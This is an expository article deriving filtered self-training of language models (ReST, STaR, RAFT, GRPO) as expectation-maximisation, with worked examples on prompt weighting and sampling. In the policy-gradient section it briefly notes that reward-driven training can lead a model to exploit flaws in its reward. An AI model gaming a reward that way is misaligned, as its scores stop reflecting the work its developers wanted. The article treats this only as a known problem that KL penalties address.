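# Reward-filtered self-training of language models as expectation-maximisation

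## The training loop and the ideas needed to analyse it

Filtered self-training is a way of improving a language model with its own outputs. The training loop samples outputs from the model, keeps those that pass a check, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats with the new model. The check may be a program that compares a final answer with the known solution, a test suite for code, a learned score with a cut-off, or a classifier that screens for harmful text. The method needs a way to tell good outputs from bad, but it doesn't need human-written solutions.

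The loop resembles expectation-maximisation (EM), an older statistical procedure that alternates between estimating missing data and refitting a model to the estimates. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) called sampling and filtering the E-step, and fine-tuning the M-step. If the loop is a form of EM, some useful theory applies to it, most importantly a guarantee that a specific quantity never gets worse from one round to the next. Whether it is a form of EM depends on details that a short description of the loop leaves out.

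### The loop

For a given prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output y. It produces the output one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of the whole is a product:

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) · p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · p_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. For most of what follows, the token-by-token structure matters less than the model being a probability distribution over whole outputs. Because the probabilities sum to one, training can make some outputs more likely only by making others less likely.

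A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores an output y for a prompt x. The simplest is a binary reward, which is 1 if a verifier accepts the output and 0 if not. A filter keeps or discards each output based on its reward. If the reward is binary, the filter keeps outputs with reward 1, but a graded reward requires choosing a threshold. The pass rate of a prompt is the probability that an output sampled for it passes the filter.

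Fine-tuning by maximum likelihood then maximises the sum of log p_θ(y | x) over the kept pairs with respect to θ. This is the usual objective for training on human demonstrations, and it contains no term for the discarded outputs.

Put together, the loop takes four lines:

1. Sample: for each training prompt x, draw N outputs from the current model.
2. Filter: score each output and keep the pairs (x, y) that pass.
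3. Refit: fine-tune by maximum likelihood on the kept pairs.
4. Repeat: make the refitted model the current model and return to line 1.

STaR, ReST and RAFT are instances of this loop, and each implements its lines differently. Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems, and generated a whole dataset before each refit. *WHALE* (2026), which tunes a model jointly with its harness (the software around the model), collects much less data between updates. It samples several attempts for each prompt in a batch, takes gradient steps on the accepted ones, and sends the new weights to the samplers before it collects more. Its loss counts only the tokens that the model generated, not user prompts or tool results. Both procedures fit the four lines, but the same theory need not apply to both.

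### EM on a mixture of two populations

Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named the EM algorithm and gave its general form in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, after many others had found special cases. The algorithm is for maximum-likelihood estimation when part of the data is missing. A mixture model is the standard example.

Suppose that measurements d₁, …, d_n come from two populations, but we don't know which population each came from. Measurements in each population follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The means μ₁ and μ₂ are unknown, as is the share w of the first population. The hidden variable is the missing label zᵢ of each measurement. Given the labels, we could estimate the means by averaging each group and w by counting, and given the means and w, we could make a good guess at the labels. EM alternates between these two steps, using the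 current estimate of one to update the other.

The E-step takes the current means and share as if they were correct and computes, for each measurement, the probability ρᵢ that it came from the first population:

ρᵢ = w·N(dᵢ; μ₁) / [w·N(dᵢ; μ₁) + (1 − w)·N(dᵢ; μ₂)]

where N(d; μ) is the height at d of the bell curve with mean μ. If the current means are 0 and 4 and the shares are equal, a measurement of 1 gets ρ = 0.98, and a measurement of 2, halfway between, gets 0.5. The M-step refits the model as though these fractions were real counts. The new μ₁ is the average of all the measurements weighted by ρᵢ, the new μ₂ is the average weighted by 1 − ρᵢ, and the new w is the mean of the ρᵢ. Nothing forces a measurement into one group.

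Dempster and colleagues also worked through a small genetic example by hand, in which EM converges quickly. Of 197 animals, 125 fall into a category that combines two finer ones, and the other three categories hold 18, 20 and 34. A single parameter determines all the proportions. With an initial guess of 0.5, the E-step splits the 125 into 100 and 25, and the M-step sets the parameter to (25 + 34)/(25 + 34 + 18 + 20) = 0.608. The maximum-likelihood value is 0.627. Each further round shrinks the remaining error to about 13% of its previous size. The paper's theory relates that ratio to how much information the missing data would have carried, with EM converging faster when less information is missing.

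The general statement uses one more function. Write d for all the observed data and z for everything hidden. The E-step computes

Q(θ′ | θ) = E[ log p(d, z; θ′) ], averaging over z drawn from p(z | d; θ),

which is the log-likelihood that the complete data would have under new parameters θ′, averaged over what the old parameters θ imply about the hidden part. The M-step chooses the θ′ that maximises Q.

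Why can the likelihood of the observed data not fall? Because log p(d; θ′) equals log p(d, z; θ′) − log p(z | d; θ′) for every z, averaging both sides over the old posterior and subtracting the same expression at θ gives

log p(d; θ′) − log p(d; θ) = [Q(θ′ | θ) − Q(θ | θ)] + KL( p(z | d; θ) ‖ p(z | d; θ′) ).

The first bracket cannot be negative, because the M-step sets θ′ to maximise Q. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The likelihood therefore cannot fall. Dempster and colleagues noted that the argument holds for any θ′ that does not lower Q, and they called this relaxed version generalised EM. It is the relevant version for neural networks, because fine-tuning by gradient steps does not find an exact maximum. The argument still requires the average in Q to be taken over the exact posterior under the current parameters, and the observed data to stay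 the same throughout.

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop below the highest value. Suppose the measurements form three equal clumps, at 0, 10 and 25, and we fit only two bell curves of spread 1. If the first curve starts out covering the clumps at 0 and 10, its mean settles at 5 and the second curve sits at 25. If the second curve starts out covering 10 and 25, its mean settles at 17.5 and the first curve stays at 0. Each arrangement produces fractions ρᵢ that reproduce it, so EM stays in either one, although the second fits far worse. EM can also stop at a saddle point. If the two curves start with identical means, every measurement gets the same ρ, and the M-step returns identical means again. A small change to the parameters frees EM from a saddle point, as Dempster and colleagues observed, but not from a local maximum.

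According to the Wikipedia article *Expectation–maximization algorithm*, the 1977 convergence analysis contained a flaw, and C. F. Jeff Wu published a correct one in 1983. Convergence analysis concerns where the sequence of estimates ends up. The short argument above, which shows that the likelihood never falls, does not depend on any convergence theorem.

### Both steps raise one bound

Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the Em Algorithm*, recast the two steps as maximising a single function, and this is the form in which machine learning mostly uses EM. Let q(z) be any distribution over the hidden variables, and define

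F(q, θ) = E_q[ log p(d, z; θ) − log q(z) ] = log p(d; θ) − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z | d; θ) ).

The second expression shows that F never exceeds the log-likelihood, so F is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The E-step fixes θ and sets q to the exact posterior, which maximises F and makes it equal to the log-likelihood. The M-step fixes q and raises F over θ, ignoring the term −log q(z) because it does not involve θ.

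The function F also justifies partial steps. Neal and Hinton used it to justify an incremental variant, in which each E-step recomputes the distribution of only one hidden variable, and found that this variant converged faster in a mixture problem. But when q falls short of the exact posterior, F can rise while the likelihood falls. Suppose F is −10 and the gap between F and the log-likelihood is 2, so the log-likelihood is −8. If an M-step raises F to −9.5 while the gap shrinks to 0.5, the log-likelihood falls to −9. A claim that a procedure "is EM" is therefore a claim about F, and it carries over to the likelihood only as far as the E-step is exact.

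### Two directions of divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is not symmetric. For a target distribution t and a model m,

forward KL: KL(t ‖ m) = Σ t(y) log[ t(y) / m(y) ]

reverse KL: KL(m ‖ t) = Σ m(y) log[ m(y) / t(y) ].

Forward KL averages over the target and reverse KL averages over the model, so the two can differ greatly. Suppose the target puts probability 0.5 on each of two outputs and none on a third. A model that puts all its probability on the first output has infinite forward KL, because it gives no probability to the second, but its reverse KL is only log 2, about 0.69. A model with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a forward KL of about 0.22 but an infinite reverse KL, because the third output has zero probability under the target.

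Forward KL is therefore usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) also uses these labels. They describe what happens when the model cannot match the target. A model flexible enough to match it exactly, and trained to the optimum, would learn the target distribution with either divergence.

Maximum likelihood training minimises forward KL, because the average of −log m(y) over samples from t equals KL(t ‖ m) plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Line 3 of the loop therefore fits the model, in forward KL, to the distribution the kept outputs came from. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the weighted version, in which the sampler and the weight on each output together determine the distribution that fine-tuning fits.

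### Policy gradient

The main rival to the loop is reinforcement learning by policy gradient. It starts from a different objective, the expected reward of the model's own samples, and moves θ along an estimate of that objective's gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ], with y drawn from p_θ(· | x).

REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms in use, raises the probability of sampled outputs that score above a baseline b(x) and lowers the probability of those that score below it (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*). The baseline does not change the expected gradient, because ∇ log p_θ averages to zero over the model's own samples, but a good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. A common choice for b(x) is the average reward of the other outputs sampled for the same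 prompt.

Pursuing reward alone can lead a model to exploit flaws in the reward, to produce degenerate text, or to collapse onto a few outputs. The usual remedy, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before training, the reference model p_ref. The objective becomes

J_β(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p_θ(· | x) ‖ p_ref(· | x) ),

where β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some practitioners set β to zero and optimise the verifier's reward by itself.

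In training with verifiable rewards, the dominant algorithm is now Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026). It samples a group of G outputs for each prompt and replaces r − b with a normalised score, which *MIRL* (2026) writes as

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ_G) / σ_G,

where μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 2 outputs out of 8 are correct, then μ_G is 0.25 and σ_G is 0.43, so each correct output gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A group with no correct output gives no signal at all, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* points out, and the same arithmetic holds for a group with no wrong one.

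Kruszewski and colleagues note that a group average is a biased baseline if it includes the output being evaluated. Before the division by σ_G, this bias only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, which doesn't change its direction. GRPO also uses a clipping rule from PPO, an earlier algorithm, to discourage updates that would move token probabilities far from those of the model that generated the samples.

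### A three-output example

Real models spread their probability over an astronomical number of outputs. A much smaller case will do for following the algebra. Take one prompt, say a short arithmetic problem, and a model that can give only three outputs:

| Output | Verdict | Probability under the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.30 |
| B | correct | 0.10 |
| C | wrong | 0.60 |

A and B are different solutions that reach the right answer, and C reaches a wrong one. When the model samples its outputs, its pass rate is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. If it always gave its most probable output, C, it would fail this prompt every time. Among the correct outputs, A is three times as probable as B.

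In the mixture, the measurements are observed, the population labels are hidden, and the likelihood is that of the measurements. In filtered self-training, no correct output has been observed from outside. There is only a prompt, a model, and a filter that accepts A and B and rejects C. To treat this as EM, we first have to define the observed data and the hidden variable, because without them there is no likelihood for EM to raise. We also have to specify the approximations involved, since a finite batch of samples replaces the exact posterior.

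## Stating the objective: which likelihood the loop maximises

The usual derivation supplies the missing observation by adding a binary variable O, called the optimality variable, which is more likely to equal 1 when the reward is higher. Training then looks for the parameters that make O = 1 most probable, as if that value had been observed. The output y is the hidden variable. With a binary reward, O records whether a sampled output passes the filter.

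### Success as the observed data

For a single prompt x, Singh and colleagues set

p(O = 1 | x, y) ∝ f(r(x, y)),

where f never goes below zero and never falls as the reward rises. The log-likelihood of success adds up all the ways in which the model could succeed:

ℓ(θ) = log p_θ(O = 1 | x) = log Σ_y p_θ(y | x) · p(O = 1 | x, y).

If the reward is binary and f leaves it unchanged, only passing outputs contribute to the sum, so ℓ is the log of the pass rate. In the three-output example, ℓ is log 0.40, or −0.92.

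Nobody can carry out this sum for a real model, because there are far too many possible outputs. The derivation therefore brings in an arbitrary distribution q over outputs, and multiplies and divides each term by q(y):

ℓ(θ) = log Σ_y q(y) · [ p_θ(y | x) · p(O = 1 | x, y) / q(y) ].

The right-hand side is now the log of an average over q. Jensen's inequality states that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs, because the log curve bends downwards. (For the numbers 1 and 4, the log of the average is 0.92 and the average of the logs is 0.69.) Moving the log inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

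ℓ(θ) ≥ E_q[ log p(O = 1 | x, y) ] − KL( q ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) = F(q, θ).

This is the ELBO from Neal and Hinton's account of EM, with success in place of the data and the output in place of the missing labels. Its first term favours outputs that are likely to count as successes, and the KL term penalises q for diverging from the current model.

The E-step holds θ fixed and looks for the q that closes the gap between F and ℓ. The gap equals KL(q ‖ q*), where

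q*(y | x) = p_θ(y | x) · f(r(x, y)) / Σ_y′ p_θ(y′ | x) · f(r(x, y′)).

So the best q is q*, the current model reweighted by f(r) and rescaled to sum to one. The unknown constant in the definition of O cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

The M-step holds q* fixed and changes the parameters to θ′. The reward term doesn't contain θ′, and neither does the part of the KL term that depends on q* alone. What remains is

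maximise Σ_y q*(y | x) · log p_θ′(y | x),

which is maximum-likelihood fine-tuning with a weight on each output. In practice a trainer samples outputs from the current model and gives each one the weight f(r), without computing the denominator of q*. For one prompt this makes no difference, since the denominator only multiplies the whole objective by a constant. With several prompts it makes a large difference, because each prompt has its own denominator.

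### One exact round on A, B and C

The starting probabilities of A, B and C are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The filter accepts A and B and rejects C, so multiplying each probability by the filter's output (1 or 0) leaves 0.30, 0.10 and 0. Dividing these by their sum, 0.40, gives posterior probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

With this q, the bound F equals the log-likelihood, −0.92. Every other q gives a smaller F. Splitting q equally between A and B gives −1.06, and putting all of it on A gives −1.20. If q puts any probability on C, F is minus infinity, because C cannot produce a success.

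If the model is flexible enough to match the posterior exactly, the M-step changes its probabilities to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and its pass rate rises from 0.40 to 1. A remains three times as probable as B because the filter accepts both, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A neural network trained on thousands of prompts will usually move only part of the way to the posterior, which generalised EM allows.

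The posterior here is a distribution over the model's outputs for a given prompt, given that the output passed. In Bayesian statistics a posterior usually describes uncertainty about parameters, but nothing in this loop represents uncertainty about θ. The prior is the current model, so it changes after every refit. By contrast, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) attributes to KL-penalised reinforcement learning a posterior whose prior is always the original model.

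### What the choice of f changes

The EM view of reward is older than language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton proposed in 1989 and that is not based on following a gradient. They mapped the rule onto a form of EM and identified conditions under which it must increase the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Gradient methods normally need small steps to guarantee an increase.

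We can calculate the increase in average reward if rewards are non-negative, f leaves them unchanged, and the model can match the posterior exactly. The new model gives each output its old probability times r/E[r], so its average reward is E[r²]/E[r], which equals E[r] + Var(r)/E[r]. The average therefore rises by the variance of the reward divided by its mean, and stays the same only if every output the model produces already earns the same reward.

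Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the argument to robot arms, where an output is a set of motor commands. Their reward was unbounded and so could not serve directly as a probability, so they transformed it with u(r) = τ·exp(−τr). Here a larger r is worse, since u falls as r grows. With a Gaussian policy, the M-step becomes a weighted least-squares fit, hence the name reward-weighted regression. They also re-estimated τ in every round. In a one-dimensional test problem, learning converged four times faster with this adaptive transformation than with a fixed one. On a simulated arm with three joints, the learned commands were almost identical to the analytical optimum.

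Singh and colleagues applied the derivation to language models with a general f, which makes several older methods special cases. We can compare these methods by giving the three outputs graded rewards of 1.0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, perhaps because C contains some sound steps. Each f then produces a different posterior from the same starting model.

| Choice of f | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
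| Starting model, before reweighting | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Identity: f(r) = r | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Threshold: 1 if r > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Exponential: exp(r) | 0.471 | 0.105 | 0.423 |
| Sharper exponential: exp(r/0.2) | 0.924 | 0.042 | 0.034 |

Under the identity, the likelihood equals the log of the expected reward, so for one prompt it has the same optimum as ordinary reinforcement learning. But it is sensitive to where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to all three rewards raises C's share of the posterior from 0.25 to 0.49, although the differences between outputs haven't changed. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 doesn't change C's share.

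If f is instead an exponential, exp(r/β), a constant added to every reward cancels, but rescaling the rewards makes the posterior sharper or flatter. Rewards can be negative, but the objective becomes the log of the average of exp(r/β), which can rank models differently from expected reward. For example, a model that always earns 0.6 has a higher expected reward than one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, whose expected reward is 0.5. With β = 0.2, however, the average of exp(r/β) is about 20 for the first model and about 75 for the second, so the second scores higher on the EM objective.

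A threshold turns graded rewards into pass or fail, and the likelihood becomes the log of the probability of passing. Singh and colleagues describe ReST as raising the threshold in successive M-steps. Each new threshold redefines O and therefore the likelihood, so EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls applies only while the threshold is fixed.

With a binary reward, the identity and any threshold between 0 and 1 give the same weights, so both filter out wrong outputs. An exponential keeps wrong outputs, with weight exp(0) = 1. That weight becomes negligible relative to exp(1/β) as β goes to zero, so discarding failures is the limit of the exponential.

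### The answer as the observed data

Many reasoning tasks come with a reference answer, and then EM has a more natural observation to work with. Call the reference answer a*, and let z be the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The training data contain a* but no reasoning, so z is missing data in the sense that Dempster and colleagues had in mind. The likelihood is the probability of the reference answer, summed over every line of reasoning that could lead to it:

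log p_θ(a* | x) = log Σ_z p_θ(z | x) · p_θ(a* | x, z).

The same steps as before give an ELBO. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, write it as a term that rewards reasoning from which the model can predict the answer, minus a KL term that keeps q close to the model's distribution over reasoning given only the question. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), the E-step draws reasoning from p_θ(z | x, a*), and the M-step fine-tunes the model on that reasoning together with the answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) approximates the gradient of the same likelihood by sampling reasoning from the model and accepting a new sample if it leads to the correct answer.

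That last procedure is the same as filtering when the output y consists of reasoning z followed by an answer, and the filter passes y exactly when that answer is a*. The probability of passing is then p_θ(a* | x), and the kept samples of reasoning follow p_θ(z | x, a*), so the two likelihoods are equal and so are the posteriors. If A and B are two ways of working out the same final answer, observing that answer gives them posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, just as observing success did.

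The two likelihoods differ when the filter accepts more than one answer. Let A end in "1/2" and B in "0.5", and let the reference be the string "1/2". If the observation is the string, the likelihood is 0.30 and the posterior is entirely on A. If the observation is the verdict of a checker that treats the two answers as equal, the likelihood is 0.40 and the posterior is again 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. The likelihoods also differ when the filter checks the format as well or the reward is graded.

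One remedy is to take the observed event to be that the answer is in the set of correct answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, define the likelihood as the probability of this event. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, object that the log of this probability has no natural interpretation as maximum likelihood unless there is only one correct answer. They compare this to classification in which several labels count as correct for the same example.

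The algebra still holds despite this objection, because EM allows observations that only narrow the possibilities to a set. In the genetic example, 125 animals fell into a category that merged two finer ones. The bound and the guarantee that the likelihood never decreases therefore carry over. But someone counted those animals, whereas the trainer stipulates the successes without having observed a process generate correct answers to each prompt. So the usual statistical reasons for trusting maximum likelihood, such as that it tends to recover the true parameters as data accumulate, do not apply here.

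Treating the reasoning z as hidden also suggests weighting each sample by the model's probability of a* given z, instead of sampling an answer and checking it. Wen and colleagues use the logarithm of this probability as their reward, so they need no verifier. If there is only one acceptable way to write the answer, this weighting removes the noise that comes from sampling answers, but otherwise the weight depends on which wording the trainer scores. Zhou and colleagues prove that sampling and checking has the lower worst-case variance when the chance of a correct answer, given the reasoning, is at least one divided by the number of acceptable answers.

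### Two objectives across many prompts

Everything so far concerned a single prompt. Training uses thousands, and there are two reasonable ways to combine them. One is the log of the average pass rate. The other is the average of the log pass rates. Write p(x) for the pass rate of prompt x, and D(x) for the share of the training set that it makes up:

log of the average: log Σ_x D(x) · p(x)

average of the logs: Σ_x D(x) · log p(x).

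If we draw a prompt x at random from D, sample an output y from the model, and observe only that y passes, the log-likelihood of that observation is the log of the average pass rate. The prompt and output are both hidden, and their joint posterior is proportional to D(x) · p_θ(y | x) for passing pairs. Sampling the same number of outputs for every prompt and keeping all that pass draws from this posterior, so it is exact EM on the log of the average pass rate, apart from sampling error. The trainer knows which prompts are in the training set, and treating the prompt as hidden only means that the likelihood sums over prompts as well as outputs.

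The average of the log success probabilities is the objective when one success is observed for every prompt. Each prompt has its own posterior, which sums to one, so each prompt must have the same total weight in the M-step. A trainer can ensure this by dividing the weight of each kept sample by the number of samples kept for its prompt.

If two prompts have pass rates of 0.40 and 0.04 and we sample 100 outputs for each, the filter keeps on average 40 outputs for the easier prompt and 4 for the harder one. Fine-tuning on all 44 gives the easier prompt ten times the weight of the harder one. If we instead give the prompts equal total weight, each of the harder prompt's 4 outputs counts ten times as much as each of the easier prompt's 40.

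A round of training can raise the average pass rate while lowering the average log pass rate, or the reverse. If two prompts start with pass rates of 0.40 and 0.04, moving them to 0.60 and 0.02 raises the average pass rate from 0.22 to 0.31 but lowers the average log pass rate from −2.07 to −2.21. Moving them to 0.30 and 0.08 instead lowers the average pass rate to 0.19 but raises the average log pass rate to −1.86. Using EM to increase one objective therefore does not guarantee an increase in the other.

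Published derivations don't always make clear which of the two likelihoods they maximise. Singh and colleagues derive their bound for a single prompt, with a q that sums to one for that prompt. Their training objective then averages r · log p_θ over all sampled pairs, without dividing by each prompt's pass rate. Read literally, the derivation leads to the average of the logs, whereas the training objective leads to the log of the average. They also capped the number of solutions kept per problem, which makes the weights more equal. Peters and Schaal avoid the ambiguity because their q sums to one over all the samples.

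The choice between the two objectives matters slightly more when rewards are graded. If f is the identity, doubling every reward on one prompt doubles that prompt's weight in the log of the average, but only adds a constant to the average of the logs, which leaves the optimum unchanged. A trainer who pools samples from a coding task scored out of 10 and a maths task scored out of 1 has chosen a weighting between them, perhaps without noticing.

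### How common methods weight the prompts

Zhou and colleagues showed that filtered fine-tuning reduces the forward KL divergence from each prompt's posterior to the model, weighting each prompt by the model's accuracy p on it. This p is the denominator that the sampled M-step omits. They found the same weight for reinforcement learning with a binary reward, where the posterior changes with the model at every step. For GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the weight is √(p/(1 − p)), ignoring clipping.

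Davis and Recht arrived at a matching result from the other end. They asked which function h(p) of the pass rate each algorithm increases, averaged over prompts. Plain REINFORCE increases p itself, GRPO something close to the arcsine of √p, and averaging over each prompt's correct samples something close to log p. Put side by side, for the two prompts above:

| Training rule | Function of p that it increases | Weight on the prompt's posterior | Pass rate 0.40 against 0.04 |
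|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every pass; binary-reward policy gradient | p | p | 10 to 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin √p | √(p/(1 − p)) | 4 to 1 |
| Equal total weight per prompt | log p | 1 | 1 to 1 |

For filtering, the first row describes the direction of the first gradient step. The gradients of the average pass rate and its log differ only by a positive factor, so they point the same way.

GRPO can correctly be described as favouring either easy or hard questions, depending on whether its weights multiply the gradient of log p or the gradient of p, where p is the pass rate. Zhou and colleagues, who describe it as biased towards easy questions, weight the gradient of log p, so equal weights correspond to maximising the average of log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as giving extra weight to hard questions, at least when pass rates are low. That paper weights the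 gradient of p, so equal weights correspond to maximising ordinary expected reward. With weights on the gradient of p, GRPO favours a prompt with pass rate 0.04 over one with pass rate 0.4 by 2.5 to 1. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, multiplying each weight by its prompt's pass rate gives the weights on the gradient of log p, which favour the easier prompt by 4 to 1.

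Equal weight is also harder to achieve than the table suggests, because a prompt with no passing sample contributes nothing. If a trainer draws N outputs per prompt, averages over those that pass and skips prompts with none, the expected weight on a prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one pass. With N = 8 this is 0.98 for the easier prompt and 0.28 for the harder one, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. With N = 64 the ratio is about 1.1 to 1, and with N = 1 it is back to 10 to 1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected update is the gradient of

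pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N,

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. More samples thus change the objective itself and don't merely reduce noise. To target log p exactly, Davis and Recht suggest sampling until a fixed number of correct answers has turned up, which at a pass rate of 0.04 means 25 samples per correct answer on average.

The choice of h matters because real training stops before the model solves every prompt. Prompts compete for the same parameters, and the weights h gives them determine which ones improve. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over the identity, and they compare the choice to that between two loss functions for classification, where the better one varies by task. Their argument concerns training that succeeds completely. With one prompt, every increasing h has the same optimum, and a model expressive enough to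 solve all the prompts would reach a pass rate of 1 on each, whichever h it trained on.

The experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggest that the effect can be large. They compare policy-gradient methods that differ mainly in how they scale each prompt's update. In a maze task with a small transformer, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline did worse with 128 samples per maze than the log-like weighting did with 4. In ImageNet classification, each picture has one correct label, so maximising log p is ordinary maximum likelihood. There, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from low initial pass rates, while the log-like weighting closely tracked standard supervised training once it had enough samples. The log-like weighting also outperformed GRPO in language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 maths prompts. These runs updated the model continually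 on fresh samples, so they are direct evidence about the weighting but only indirect evidence about a loop that generates a large dataset before each refit.

Errors in the filter can be a reason to leave hard prompts with less weight, though. Suppose that for both prompts 1 sampled output in 100 is a false pass, a wrong output that the filter accepts. The easier prompt then has 1 false pass among its 40 kept samples, and the harder prompt has 1 among 4. If the trainer keeps every pass, false passes make up 2 of 44 samples, or about 5% of the training weight. With equal weight per prompt, they make up about 14%.

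## Sampling and filtering: how close each method comes to the E-step

The E-step requires the posterior q*, which is the current model reweighted by f(r) and normalised for each prompt. In practice, a trainer has only a finite set of kept outputs, whose distribution depends on how the trainer sampled and selected them. Sampling from a slightly different model, or keeping only the best output instead of every passing one, can change that distribution a lot.

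### A test for the E-step

Two choices describe the sampling half of any method. One is the sampler s(y | x), the distribution from which outputs come. The other is the weight w(x, y) that each output gets in the fine-tuning loss. A filter is a weight of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Multiplying the two and rescaling for each prompt gives the induced target:

t(y | x) = s(y | x) · w(x, y) / w̄(x), where w̄(x) = Σ_y s(y | x) · w(x, y).

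Weighted fine-tuning fits this distribution, as *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* proves. With θ′ for the new parameters, the proof takes two lines:

Σ_y s(y | x) · w(x, y) · [−log p_θ′(y | x)] = w̄(x) · Σ_y t(y | x) · [−log p_θ′(y | x)]

= w̄(x) · KL( t(· | x) ‖ p_θ′(· | x) ) + w̄(x) · H(t).

H(t) is the entropy of t, which doesn't depend on θ′, so only the KL term affects training. The factor w̄(x) weights each prompt relative to the others and doesn't affect which outputs training makes more likely for that prompt.

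In EM terms, t is the trainer's implicit choice of the auxiliary distribution q. The sampling step is an E-step only if t equals q*, which requires s · w to be proportional to p_θ · f(r). If the sampler is the current model, the weight f(r) is enough. Any other sampler needs a further factor of p_θ/s, called an importance weight, to correct for outputs that it produces too often or too rarely. The sampler must also give some probability to every output that has nonzero probability under the posterior, because weighting can't recover outputs that are never sampled.

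A method that fails this test may still train a good model. Fine-tuning on a t other than q* still raises F, but F starts KL(t ‖ q*) below the log-likelihood, so the likelihood can fall even as F rises. The choice of t also determines which correct solutions the model learns, which affects how it handles other prompts.

The same paper tabulates the induced targets of seven methods and compares them with the Boltzmann target, p_ref · exp(r/β) rescaled to sum to one, which is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective J_β. Only the paper's own method, BOLT, matches this target in general, because it samples from the reference model and weights each output by exp(r/β). ReST doesn't match it, because it keeps every output whose reward clears a threshold. ReST can match the EM posterior, however, because a threshold is a valid choice of f. BOLT matches the EM posterior when f is exponential, but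 only while the current model is still the reference model.

The table shows the induced targets for the three-output example. The current model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, and only A and B are correct. The last row assumes that the model, when given the right answer, generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Method | Sampler | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
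| ReST-EM or one-round fine-tuning, temperature 1 | current model | 1 for a pass, otherwise 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The same, temperature 0.5 | sharpened model | 1 for a pass, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| TRICE, with the model held fixed | stored passing output | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| RAFT, K = 2 | better of two outputs | 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| STaR, greedy decoding | most probable output | 1 for a pass, otherwise 0 | none kept | none kept | none kept |
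| STaR, rationalisation | model shown the answer | 1 for a pass, otherwise 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 |

The exact posterior is 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

### Methods that sample from the current model

Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM comes closest to the textbook E-step. It samples outputs from the current model and keeps those that pass the filter, so the kept outputs follow the posterior, apart from sampling error.

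The sampling temperature can make an implementation depart from this. Temperature divides the model's score for each possible next token before the scores become probabilities, so a value below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. If A, B and C were single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would square their probabilities to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.36 before rescaling. After filtering, A would then have 90% of the target instead of 75%. An importance weight could correct this, but plain filtering doesn't use one, and the effect can compound from one round to the next.

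Singh and colleagues describe rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) as a single round of ReST-EM. Its one E-step is as exact as ReST-EM's if the model generates its own samples. However, Zhou and colleagues note that the sampler in this kind of training may instead be a stronger teacher model. The kept outputs then follow the teacher's posterior. If the teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the student trains on B eight times as often as A, even though the student was more likely to find A on its own. The teacher's outputs may be excellent training data, but the step is closer to imitating the teacher than to EM on the student's likelihood.

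Removing duplicates changes the target too. With enough samples, a trainer who keeps one copy of each distinct correct output ends up with A and B in equal numbers. Capping the number of solutions per prompt does not change the target if the trainer picks which ones to keep at random.

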